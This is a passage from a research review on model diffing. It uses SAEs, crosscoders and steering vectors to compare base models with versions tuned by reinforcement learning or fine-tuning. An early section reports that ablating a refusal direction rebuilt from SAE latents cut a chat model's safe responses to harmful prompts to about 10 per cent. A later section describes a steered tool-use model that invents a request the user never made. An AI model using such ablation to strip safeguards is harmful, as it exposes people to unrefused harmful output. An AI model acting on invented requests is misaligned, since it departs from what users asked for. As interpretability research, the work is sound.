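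The small loss from swapping the models is better evidence, but it is an average, so it is a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a new direction accounted for 5 per cent of the variance on 1 per cent of tokens, an SAE that captured none of it would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of explained variance.

### The refusal test

Refusal is one of these rare behaviours, and Galichin and colleagues examined it separately in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions. They then measured how much more active each latent in the base-trained SAE was on the harmful instructions than on the harmless ones, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. Only five latents were among the 64 with the largest differences in both models.

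Next, they tried to rebuild the refusal direction as a weighted sum of the top latents' decoder vectors, using only non-negative weights. The table gives the cosine similarity between the result and the true direction.

| Latents used | Selected in the chat model | Selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The researchers also tested whether the rebuilt directions control refusal in the chat model. Without intervention, the model responded safely to all 100 harmful prompts. Ablating the direction built from 64 chat-selected latents cut the share of safe responses to about 10 per cent, as low as ablating the true direction did. Ablating the direction built from base-selected latents cut it only to about 70 per cent. On harmless prompts, adding the chat-selected direction made the model refuse about half the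 time, compared with less than 5 per cent of the time for the base-selected one.

A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for about 26 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51²), whereas 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would account for less than 3 per cent. But the other 74 per cent could contain structure that tuning added. The successful interventions do not rule this out, because a direction that captures only part of the mechanism may be enough to switch refusal on and off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that geometrically distinct refusal directions all raise or lower refusal to a similar degree, and differ more in how the model refuses.

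The missing part need not be new, either. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of a single chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few latents, and one trained on chat data did better. Since the model was the same, the poor fit came from the SAE's training text. Galichin's SAE was also trained on pretraining text, so it might fit badly even if the base model had every component of refusal.

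The contrast between chat-selected and base-selected latents follows partly from the method. In terms of the SAE's latents, the refusal direction r is approximately

r ≈ Σ (mean f on harmful prompts − mean f on harmless prompts) W

where f is a latent's activation in the chat model and W its decoder vector. Ranking latents by the difference in brackets picks out the largest terms of this very sum. The base ranking picks out the largest terms for a different direction, the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. There was little reason to expect those latents to rebuild the chat model's direction.

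The two models were also read at different tokens. The chat model was read at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that comes just before a reply. The base model has no template, so it was read at a line break after the instruction. The small overlap of five latents therefore reflects both the tuning and the difference in tokens. Running the chat model on the plain format as well would help separate the two effects.

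The test shows that latents learned only from the base model, on ordinary text, are enough to turn off refusal in the chat model. A diff that listed only new features could miss these latents. The test does not show which kind of training was responsible, because chat models typically go through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### One base model trained in two ways

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding only the final answer, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on correct worked solutions from a larger model.

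Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both made Qwen3-4B better at mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 26 per cent to 77 with reinforcement learning and to 68 with fine-tuning. The results diverged outside mathematics. Accuracy on the science questions in SciQ rose from 79 per cent to 90 after reinforcement learning but fell to 52 after fine-tuning.

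The researchers trained a crosscoder on each tuned model and its base, and compared relative decoder norms. Most latents scored close to 0.5 for both tuned models. After fine-tuning, a substantial number scored above 0.8, and some came close to 1. Others scored near 0, which means they were exclusive to the base model. After reinforcement learning, very few latents were near either extreme. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained one crosscoder on all three models, and when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

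This distribution would be expected if reinforcement learning mainly reweights existing features. But it would also appear if reinforcement learning had changed very little, because the relative decoder norm barely responds to reweighting. The set-up may also have exaggerated the contrast. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 50 times higher. Half the text for the crosscoders was reasoning by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and was probably closer to the fine-tuning examples than to the reinforcement-learned model's own writing. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can make shared latents look exclusive.

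*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning also repurposes shared features for reasoning and suppresses some features that only the base model uses. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore more likely one of degree.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked how large a difference between models must be to exceed the difference between two runs of the same training. They applied a single SAE, trained on the base model, to many tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. For each version, they listed the 10,000 pairs of latents, one from layer 14 and one from layer 22, that were most strongly active together. They measured the distance between two models as the share of all pairs on either model's list that appeared on only one list.

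| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.7 to 6.2 per cent | 3.4 to 3.8 per cent |
| GRPO | 3.4 to 3.9 per cent | 3.5 to 3.9 per cent |

GRPO improved the model at calling functions, its training task, but the GRPO runs were no closer to one another than to the base model. They would have been closer if they had all made the same large change. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. The GRPO training was light, at 100 to 300 steps. They also measured activations only at the last token of 500 general prompts, so they could easily have missed a feature that GRPO reweighted only during function calls.

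Comparing a final model with its original base can also hide what reinforcement learning did. In *OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder*, Savianto compared a model just before and just after its RLVR stage, so the earlier version had already had other post-training. The features that RLVR modified most were about twice as selective for reasoning as those it left alone. Over the whole post-training process, this relationship was reversed.

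### Turnover during training

To follow the change over time, Shi and colleagues also saved a checkpoint after each fifth of training, fitted a separate crosscoder to each checkpoint paired with the base model, and listed the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model. Many of the same latents stayed on the list throughout fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the lists from neighbouring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising features before it settles.

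Separate crosscoders are weak evidence for this conclusion because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a latent with a given number in one crosscoder need not match the latent with that number in another. Even training on the same data can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features recurred under a different random seed. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with a fixed number of active latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that latents which fail to recur individually still concentrate in regions of activation space that do recur. A diff could therefore fail to match a latent even though the underlying structure had not changed.

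The high overlap for fine-tuning shows that the crosscoders were at least partly comparable. But the lists for reinforcement learning were probably less stable to begin with. If few latents score well above 0.5, the fiftieth and the five-hundredth may have almost the same score, and small fitting errors can determine which one is listed. Fitting several crosscoders to the same checkpoint would show how much the lists change without further training of the model.

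Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided the problem by fitting one SAE to activations pooled from the base model and 13 GRPO checkpoints. Each latent then keeps its meaning throughout. Their base was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had instruction tuning. They measured a latent's drift as

drift = mean activation at the last checkpoint − mean activation in the base model

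and also recorded how often each latent was active. The change was smooth and concentrated in about ten latents. The largest drift was 0.060 at layer 27, near the model's output, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The amplified latents responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while the suppressed ones responded more to the objects and units in a problem.

These results do not directly contradict the turnover, because the models and measurements differ. But gradual change in a fixed dictionary makes it more likely that some of the turnover came from refitting the crosscoder.

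Du and colleagues then added the amplified directions to the base model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, close to the fully trained model's 17.5 per cent. Adding random directions did not raise it as high. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed only modestly, so the amplified features mostly helped the model present answers it could already work out. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

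The trained model also depended on a small set of arithmetic features. Ablating these features substantially reduced its accuracy, while comparable random ablations had little effect. Adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain, possibly because the features help only at the right points in a calculation, whereas steering adds them at every token.

### Comparing activations where only one model succeeds

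To find features behind the gains outside mathematics, Shi and colleagues looked at activations instead of decoder norms. They took questions that the reinforcement-learned model answered correctly and the base model did not. For each latent k, they calculated

score_k = average of (f_k in the tuned model − f_k in the base model)

at the last token of the question. They kept the latents that scored at least 20 per cent of the highest value on a benchmark, and then only those that qualified on all five benchmarks. This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

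This score can find reweighted features with a relative decoder norm of 0.5. However, it uses a separate activation for each model, computed with only that model's part of the shared encoder, and the two parts can differ. If a latent's encoder vector is twice as long for the tuned model as for the base model, the latent can score highly even when the models' activations are identical. Passing the same activation through both parts would reveal this difference between them.

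The researchers then set the selected latents to zero in the tuned model and to a fixed high value in the base model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the selected questions. They did not use PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, to choose the latents.

| Benchmark | Latents zeroed, Qwen3-4B | Latents zeroed, Qwen2.5-7B | Latents amplified, Qwen3-4B | Latents amplified, Qwen2.5-7B |
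|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The choice of questions inflates these effects. On the selected questions, the tuned model starts at 100 per cent and the base model at 0, so any disturbance can only lower the tuned model's score and raise the base model's. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so every change the base model makes is a correction, and a gain of 28 points means only that it changed its answer on 28 per cent of the questions. OpenBookQA has four options, so a base model that switched every answer at random to one of the other three would gain about 33 points. The gain of 55.6 points on SciQ is harder to explain this way, unless the right answer was often the base model's close second choice.

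Before training, the model may already have been able to answer many of the selected questions some of the time. Du and colleagues similarly selected 29 mathematics problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. When they sampled answers from the base model, 23.5 per cent were correct, and it solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts.

Shi and colleagues do not report a control with random latents, which is a serious gap. When Fujisawa and Kondo used such a control, they could not detect an effect specific to the latents they ablated. Shi's latents might have a specific effect, particularly since they also affected benchmarks that were not used to select them, but the published results are not enough to tell.

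The intervention results also leave out questions that only the base model answered correctly. Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 77.6 to 76.1 per cent after tuning, so there were more of these than of the selected kind, which only the tuned model answered correctly. Results for the full benchmarks would show whether amplifying the latents helps on balance. The latents could also be scored on questions that both models answer correctly. If the same latents score highest there, they probably reflect a general shift at the last token rather than the ability to generalise.

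### Features specific to a tool-using model

Some evidence suggests instead that reinforcement learning adds features of its own. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them dedicated-feature crosscoders. They counted a response as correct if it called one of the tools listed in the prompt.

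In one of the dedicated-feature crosscoders, turning up a single latent from the tuned model's partition raised that model's tool correctness by 65 percentage points across 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). A standard crosscoder needed 33 latents for a similar gain of 70 points. The single latent detected structure, activating on the markers around tool calls and responses.

This shows that the exclusive partition concentrates a useful control in one place, but not that the control is new, since the latent could be a copy of a feature that the base model also has. Steering with 38 latents from the shared partition raised correctness by 62.5 points, nearly as much, so the two models share much of the relevant structure. The researchers describe the exclusive partition as a filter that concentrates the most specific features but does not contain the whole difference between the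 models.

The measure also rewards calling a tool even when none is needed. In one example, the tuned model found the request unclear and asked what the user wanted. With the latent turned up, it invented a request to split a list of numbers into groups and called the right tool for that, which counted as an improvement.

When the researchers replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there, tool correctness unexpectedly rose in both models, which bears on whether the features are new. The tuned model's score rose from 19 per cent to an average of 50.1 per cent, and the base model's rose from zero to an average of 6.8 per cent without any training. The base model named suitable tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format with any of the 48 crosscoders.

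Shportko and colleagues attribute this spillover to a tool-related signal that leaked into the shared decoder weights while the crosscoder trained on both models. On their account, reinforcement learning may have created the signal, and the crosscoder carried it over to the base model. Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to choose a tool, and the reconstruction amplified this ability. Half the crosscoders' training examples concerned tool use, so their dictionaries probably represent tool-related concepts well and discard other information. Amplification is plausible because the reconstruction also improved the tuned model, bringing out an ability that it already had but often failed to show.

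Training an ordinary SAE on the same text, using only the base model, could help decide between these explanations. If its reconstructions also led the base model to name tools, the signal could not have come from reinforcement learning. The researchers did not report this test or try to elicit tool use from the base model with a better prompt. They do not claim that reinforcement learning installed an ability the base model entirely lacked.

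The required format is a better candidate for something new, since it never spilled over. But the base model might also have features for structured text that reinforcement learning tied to tool requests. If adding the single latent's direction to the base model made it write correctly formatted calls, this would suggest that it already had the necessary features and lacked only the signal to use them.

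### What a diff has to record

To detect reweighting and re-gating, a diff must record three things for each feature in each model: its activation rate (the share of tokens on which it is active), its average strength on those tokens, and which tokens they are. The third is needed because a feature can be active equally often and equally strongly in two models, but on different tokens.

These hypothetical cases show why a single average is not enough. In each, the base model uses a feature at strength 1 on 4 per cent of tokens. Mean activation is the rate multiplied by the strength. Overlap is the number of tokens on which both models use the feature, divided by the number on which at least one does.

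| Change in the tuned model | Rate | Strength | Mean activation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4% | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Also active on new tokens | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Active on half the old tokens, twice as strongly | 2% | 2 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Half the old tokens replaced by new ones | 4% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Drift in mean activation, the main measure that Du and colleagues use, would reveal only the first of the three changes, and their record of activation rates would reveal the second. The third shows up only in the overlap between the tokens on which each model uses the feature. This measure applies the Intersection Ratio of Galichin and colleagues to one feature across many tokens instead of many features on one token. To interpret this change, a researcher would read examples from the tokens on which only one model uses the feature, because the strongest examples overall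 may look the same in both models.

The overlap is meaningful only if both models' activations come from the same positions in the same text and pass through the same encoder. Even then, the dictionary may be unsuitable. Dumas and colleagues applied a base model's SAE to a chat model and scored each latent by how much better it explained the chat model's activations than the base model's. The latents identified as specific to the chat model were not interpretable, but SAEs trained on the chat model, or on the difference between the models, produced interpretable ones. A dictionary trained on activations from both models, as in Du and colleagues' work, may at least learn features that the base model lacks.

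Detecting changes in how often a feature activates takes much more text when the feature is rare. Suppose the models process separate texts, each token counts as an independent observation, and a change must exceed five standard errors, which is strict enough to avoid most false alarms among 65,536 latents. Detecting a rise in activation rate from 4 to 5 per cent then takes about 21,000 tokens per model. For a feature initially active on one token in 100,000, detecting the same proportional increase takes about 90 million tokens per model. Giving both models the same text reduces these numbers, but neighbouring tokens are not independent, which increases them.

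A reliable difference between two models may still be specific to one training run. Chen and colleagues recommend repeating the training with different seeds and comparing the change from the base model with the differences between runs. A few repeats give only limited certainty. If training had no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs, the base model would be like one more run, so with four repeats it would have up to a one in five chance of differing most from the others.

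## Learning when to use an existing mechanism

Training can change what triggers a mechanism while leaving the mechanism itself intact. It can also change how later layers use the signal, with the trigger unchanged. Either change can greatly alter a model's behaviour without adding a feature at the layer that a diff compares.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) produced a clean example of a changed trigger in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles in which codes replaced the numbers, so the model could not just rely on arithmetic it already knew. Half the puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and the other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. The worked solutions reasoned either forwards from the start or backwards from the result, chosen at random, although each direction suits only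 one kind of puzzle. The fine-tuned model also chose at random and got about 80 per cent right. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, rewarding only the final answer, and it learned to match the direction to the puzzle. Its accuracy on the longer puzzles reached at least 95 per cent.

The model reasoned forwards on about half the puzzles both before and after reinforcement learning, so a feature marking that decision could have the same activation rate and strength in both models. As in the earlier example where new tokens replaced half the old ones, only comparing where the feature activates in each model would reveal the change.

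### Rebuilding the difference from parts

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, looks for the same kind of change in full-sized reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In their method, which they call constructive model diffing, the researchers try to build the difference between the base model and the reasoning model out of simple parts, rather than search the two models for it. They add these parts to the base model and measure how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers.

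They first build a taxonomy of reasoning behaviours. The reasoning model answers about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence it writes. They then train an SAE with very few latents, usually 5 to 15 in the final versions, of which at most three can be active in a sentence. With so few latents, each one comes to represent a broad category such as "algebraic manipulation steps" or "answer declarations". Another language model labels the categories. For one reasoning model, a person independently labelled the 15 categories, and 14 of those labels fully or partly matched the language model's. Across five random seeds, 93 per cent of the categories recurred, far more than Paulo and Belrose found with large SAEs.

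Next, the researchers train a steering vector in the base model for each category. They run the base model on text that the reasoning model generated and mark the tokens the base model would not have predicted. At each of these positions, the SAE assigns a category based on the reasoning model's activation. Training adjusts that category's vector so that adding it to the base model's activations, a little over a third of the way through the layers, makes the reasoning model's token more likely. A small extra network sets the strength of each addition. The base model's weights stay fixed.

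The last part, the trigger, comes from the reasoning model. At each step, both models process the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. Otherwise, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activation to select a category, the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model, and the steered base model generates the token.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closes:

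recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Another four were trained by distillation, here meaning supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table averages recovery over three sets of mathematics problems.

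| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3% | 13–18% |
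| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 19% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 20% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 22–29% |

The four reinforcement-learned models average about 76 per cent, with 5 to 12 per cent of tokens steered. The paper gives 11 per cent for distillation, which matches the average of the four distilled models and QwQ together. Without QwQ, the average is about 8 per cent. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones or substantially changes the old ones.

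The 32B models are the fairest to compare, because all three started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored between 96 and 98 per cent on MATH500 after training. Steering the base model with the parts from Open-Reasoner-Zero raised its score by about 21 percentage points, while using the parts from either of the other two raised it by only 5.

Even here, the training method may not be the only cause. The most common categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B were calculation steps, which base models write anyway, while the distilled models' categories included more restating of the problem and prompting themselves. The vectors also came from text cut off at 2,048 tokens. Distilled models can write much more than that, so their vectors may mostly reflect the start of their responses. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that recovery could be low because they failed to find good vectors.

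Some of the recovered gap may have little to do with reasoning. The base models received a bare question-and-answer prompt. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 70 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 77 per cent. A larger model is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so the prompt probably failed to bring out some of the 32B model's ability. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap without any steering.

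The paper also argues that crosscoders are poorly suited to this kind of difference because they assume that linear features can explain it. A rule for coordinating several mechanisms over a long piece of reasoning may not correspond to any single direction in activation space. For example, a model might check its work only if the last result looks wrong, it has not already checked that result, and the problem is hard enough. A crosscoder could have a good latent for each condition and another for checking, all shared between the models, and still have nothing that represents the link between the conditions and the checking. Triggers can still have directions of their own. In the hybrid, the categories are SAE latents, and choosing between them only requires comparing their activations.

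### What the hybrid borrows

The hybrid has to run the reasoning model on every token to find where the two models disagree, so it might succeed because it has access to the better model's decisions, not because the base model has the right mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. For these pairs, the full hybrid recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500.

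| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered in the two pairs |
|---|---|
| Random category at each disagreement | 20 to 28% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

Access to the disagreements is therefore not enough. The hybrid lost roughly two thirds of its recovery when it used trained vectors at the right positions but with random categories. The test with random directions shows that the network setting the strength cannot produce the recovery alone. It is a weak test of the vectors, though, because a strong push in a meaningless direction would harm almost any model.

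All of the controls still use the reasoning model. Each disagreement shows that the reasoning model would not pick the base model's first choice, and this information may help a lot. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) examined the token positions where a base model and its reinforcement-learned successor differed most. At these positions, the successor's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for one training method and more than 90 per cent for another. Ruling out the base model's first choice would therefore often leave only one or two serious candidates.

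The same team let a base model write the answer but took the next token from the reinforcement-learned model wherever the two differed strongly. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, substituting about 4 per cent of the tokens was enough to match the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy. Substituting a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the reinforcement-learned model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. Neither experiment used steering vectors, so a base model can match a reasoning model with its help on a few tokens whether or not a handful of vectors can represent what the reasoning model learned. The hybrid adds evidence that a choice among 5 to 15 categories can replace most of that help.

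Another useful control would block the base model's first choice at each disagreement and use its second choice, without steering. A stricter test would train the trigger using only the base model's activations. If that hybrid also recovered most of the gap, the base model would already contain both the mechanism and the information needed to decide when to use it.

### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

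A change in how later layers use a signal is harder to see than a changed trigger. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The paper compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

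The researchers had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in 300 pieces of reasoning by the distilled model. They then ran both models on this text. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over the text in general. The best results came from layer 10 of 32 and from tokens about 8 to 13 positions before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

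Adding a direction taken from the base model to the reasoning model's activations reliably made the reasoning model backtrack, about as well as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that the reasoning model uses as a cue. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model backtrack in response to a signal that already existed in the base model.

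Let x be how far an activation points along the direction at layer 10. The later layers turn x into a probability of backtracking, g_B(x) in the base model and g_T(x) in the tuned model. Suppose x is 2 in both models at some token, but g_B(2) is 0.1 per cent and g_T(2) is 20 per cent. The tuned model is then 200 times as likely to backtrack, but a diff that compares x would miss this because the change is entirely in g, which depends on the weights of the later layers.

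The match in the real models is less exact. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so about 55% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Some of the rest may be a real change, though the base direction worked without it. Relative decoder norm, a standard crosscoder score, compares only lengths, so it would not reflect the difference in angle.

Ward and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof rather than a full account of backtracking. The direction is present on many tokens where the model does not backtrack and sometimes absent where it does. They suggest it is one of several cues. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, but much less than the backtracking direction did.

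This result makes the hybrid's result on distillation harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair of models and recovered none of the gap. But their method steers the base model, and Ward's experiment shows that the base model can have a relevant direction without responding to it. Low recovery could therefore mean that fine-tuning created new representations, or that it changed later layers so that they respond to existing ones. Constructive diffing detects a changed trigger well, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

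A diff at a later layer is more likely to find the change, since the models must differ somewhere before they write different words. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the same pair at layer 15. They estimated how much each of the 32,768 latents contributed to the probability of "wait" in the reasoning model, rather than starting from the decoder norms, and examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Both lists contained many shared latents, which a search for exclusive ones would have skipped. Both also contained latents specific to the reasoning model, with more in the list that lowered the probability. Some of these may be false alarms because the crosscoder used the L1 penalty, and the researchers advise caution about the classification.

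Another way to catch a changed response is to compare what the layers compute rather than the activations they produce. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this for the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. They put the base model's MLPs back into a reasoning model and trained a small sparse network beside each one to make up the difference between its output and that of the MLP it replaced. Each feature of these networks represents a change in computation, even if the activations it reads were already in the base model.

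In a 7B distilled model, Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5 per cent of the total. The behaviour otherwise depended largely on the base model's computation. Removing those features from the sparse networks more than halved answer length without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. However, the method keeps the tuned model's attention, so it cannot attribute a change to attention. A feature also doesn't show whether the computation is fundamentally new or only a rescaled version of an old one.

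Some changes to a trigger might not need a feature. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single steering vector at one layer of an otherwise frozen model often recovers a substantial part of the gains from full training on reasoning benchmarks. A vector that is the same on every token carries no information about when to act, but it can still shift the thresholds of later components. Suppose a neuron becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and the input reaches 0.9 after a mistake and 0.3 elsewhere. Adding 0.2 everywhere makes the neuron active only after mistakes. A crosscoder can absorb this constant into the tuned model's decoder bias, so no latent has to represent it. Comparing the two models' average activations would reveal the shift, but not which thresholds it crossed.

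### How averages hide rare decisions

A trigger matters only on the minority of tokens where a model selects an action. If a feature's activation rises by 1.0 on 2 per cent of tokens and stays the same on the rest, its average shift is 0.02. Ranking features by average shift would place it below a feature that drifts by 0.05 on every token with no effect on behaviour.

With enough text, the smaller average is still easy to detect. If activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 and tokens count as independent, a shift of 0.02 exceeds five standard errors after about 125,000 tokens per model, and diffs often use millions. Researchers can still miss it because they inspect only the top of a ranked list. If they knew which tokens to compare, they would see a shift of 1.0 and could detect it with 50 such tokens per model.

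There is good evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates its effects in this way. *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using answers that the trained versions had written. At each token it measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' predictions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was close to zero on more than 98 per cent of tokens for SimpleRL, a fairly conservative training recipe, and on more than 83 per cent for DAPO, which allows larger updates. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

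The strongest differences tended to come near the start of an answer, where a model chooses its approach, with a smaller rise near the end. They also depended on context. The word "the" was among the most common tokens where the models diverged strongly, but the models agreed on most of its occurrences. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on training text that neither model had written. The model trained with reinforcement learning was much more confident than the base model on a few tokens, often words such as "Therefore" and "So", and only slightly more confident elsewhere.

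The substitution experiments show that these few tokens matter.

| Text written by | Tokens substituted from the other model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with SimpleRL tokens | 3.9% (about 38 per answer) | 8% to over 25% |
| SimpleRL model, with base tokens | 5.0% (about 29) | 26% to about 8% |
| Base model, with DAPO tokens | 7.8% (about 280) | 8% to over 44% |
| DAPO model, with base tokens | 10.1% (about 173) | 45% to about 8% |

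Two models can make similar predictions even when their activations differ. On most tokens where the two models agreed, the base model was already nearly certain of the next word, so even a sizeable internal change might not have affected the prediction. Training may also have shifted many features slightly on those tokens.

Still, comparing the models' predictions takes little compute and can help researchers choose where to look. They could run both models on the tuned model's answers, find the tokens where the predictions diverge most, and compare activations only there. Ward's result suggests including the preceding dozen or so tokens, because the cue for a decision can come before the word that reveals it. This would undo the dilution, but it would not help when the tuned model responds differently to the same activation. Detecting that requires comparing activations at a later layer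 or comparing the computation itself.

### The dispute over new skills

If reinforcement learning could only select among existing mechanisms, a diff that found no new features would be unsurprising. Researchers disagree about whether it has this limit. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning often raises success in a few attempts without expanding the set of problems the model can solve in many. The paper on ProRL, a method for unusually long training, replied that enough training lets a model solve some problems that the earlier model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

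Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL's models in *The Invisible Leash?*, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. ProRL started from a distilled 1.5B model, so the starting model had already learned to reason at length. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and ProRL's second version both solved 2,388 at least once. ProRL solved another 48 that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved another 175 that ProRL didn't.

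Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised success on the first attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but both it and the starting model reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On a task about counting legs, ProRL did better on the first attempt (28 per cent against 4), but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40 per cent of the questions and ProRL 30. On three tasks, including a larger graph-colouring problem, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

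A model given a thousand attempts can guess a number correctly, so these counts make the starting model look more capable than it is on tasks such as counting legs. Some questions would also switch between solved and unsolved if the researchers sampled the same model twice, so a few of the 48 gains may be due to chance. Failing every attempt does not establish that a model lacks an ability, because after 1,024 independent failures its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

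Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

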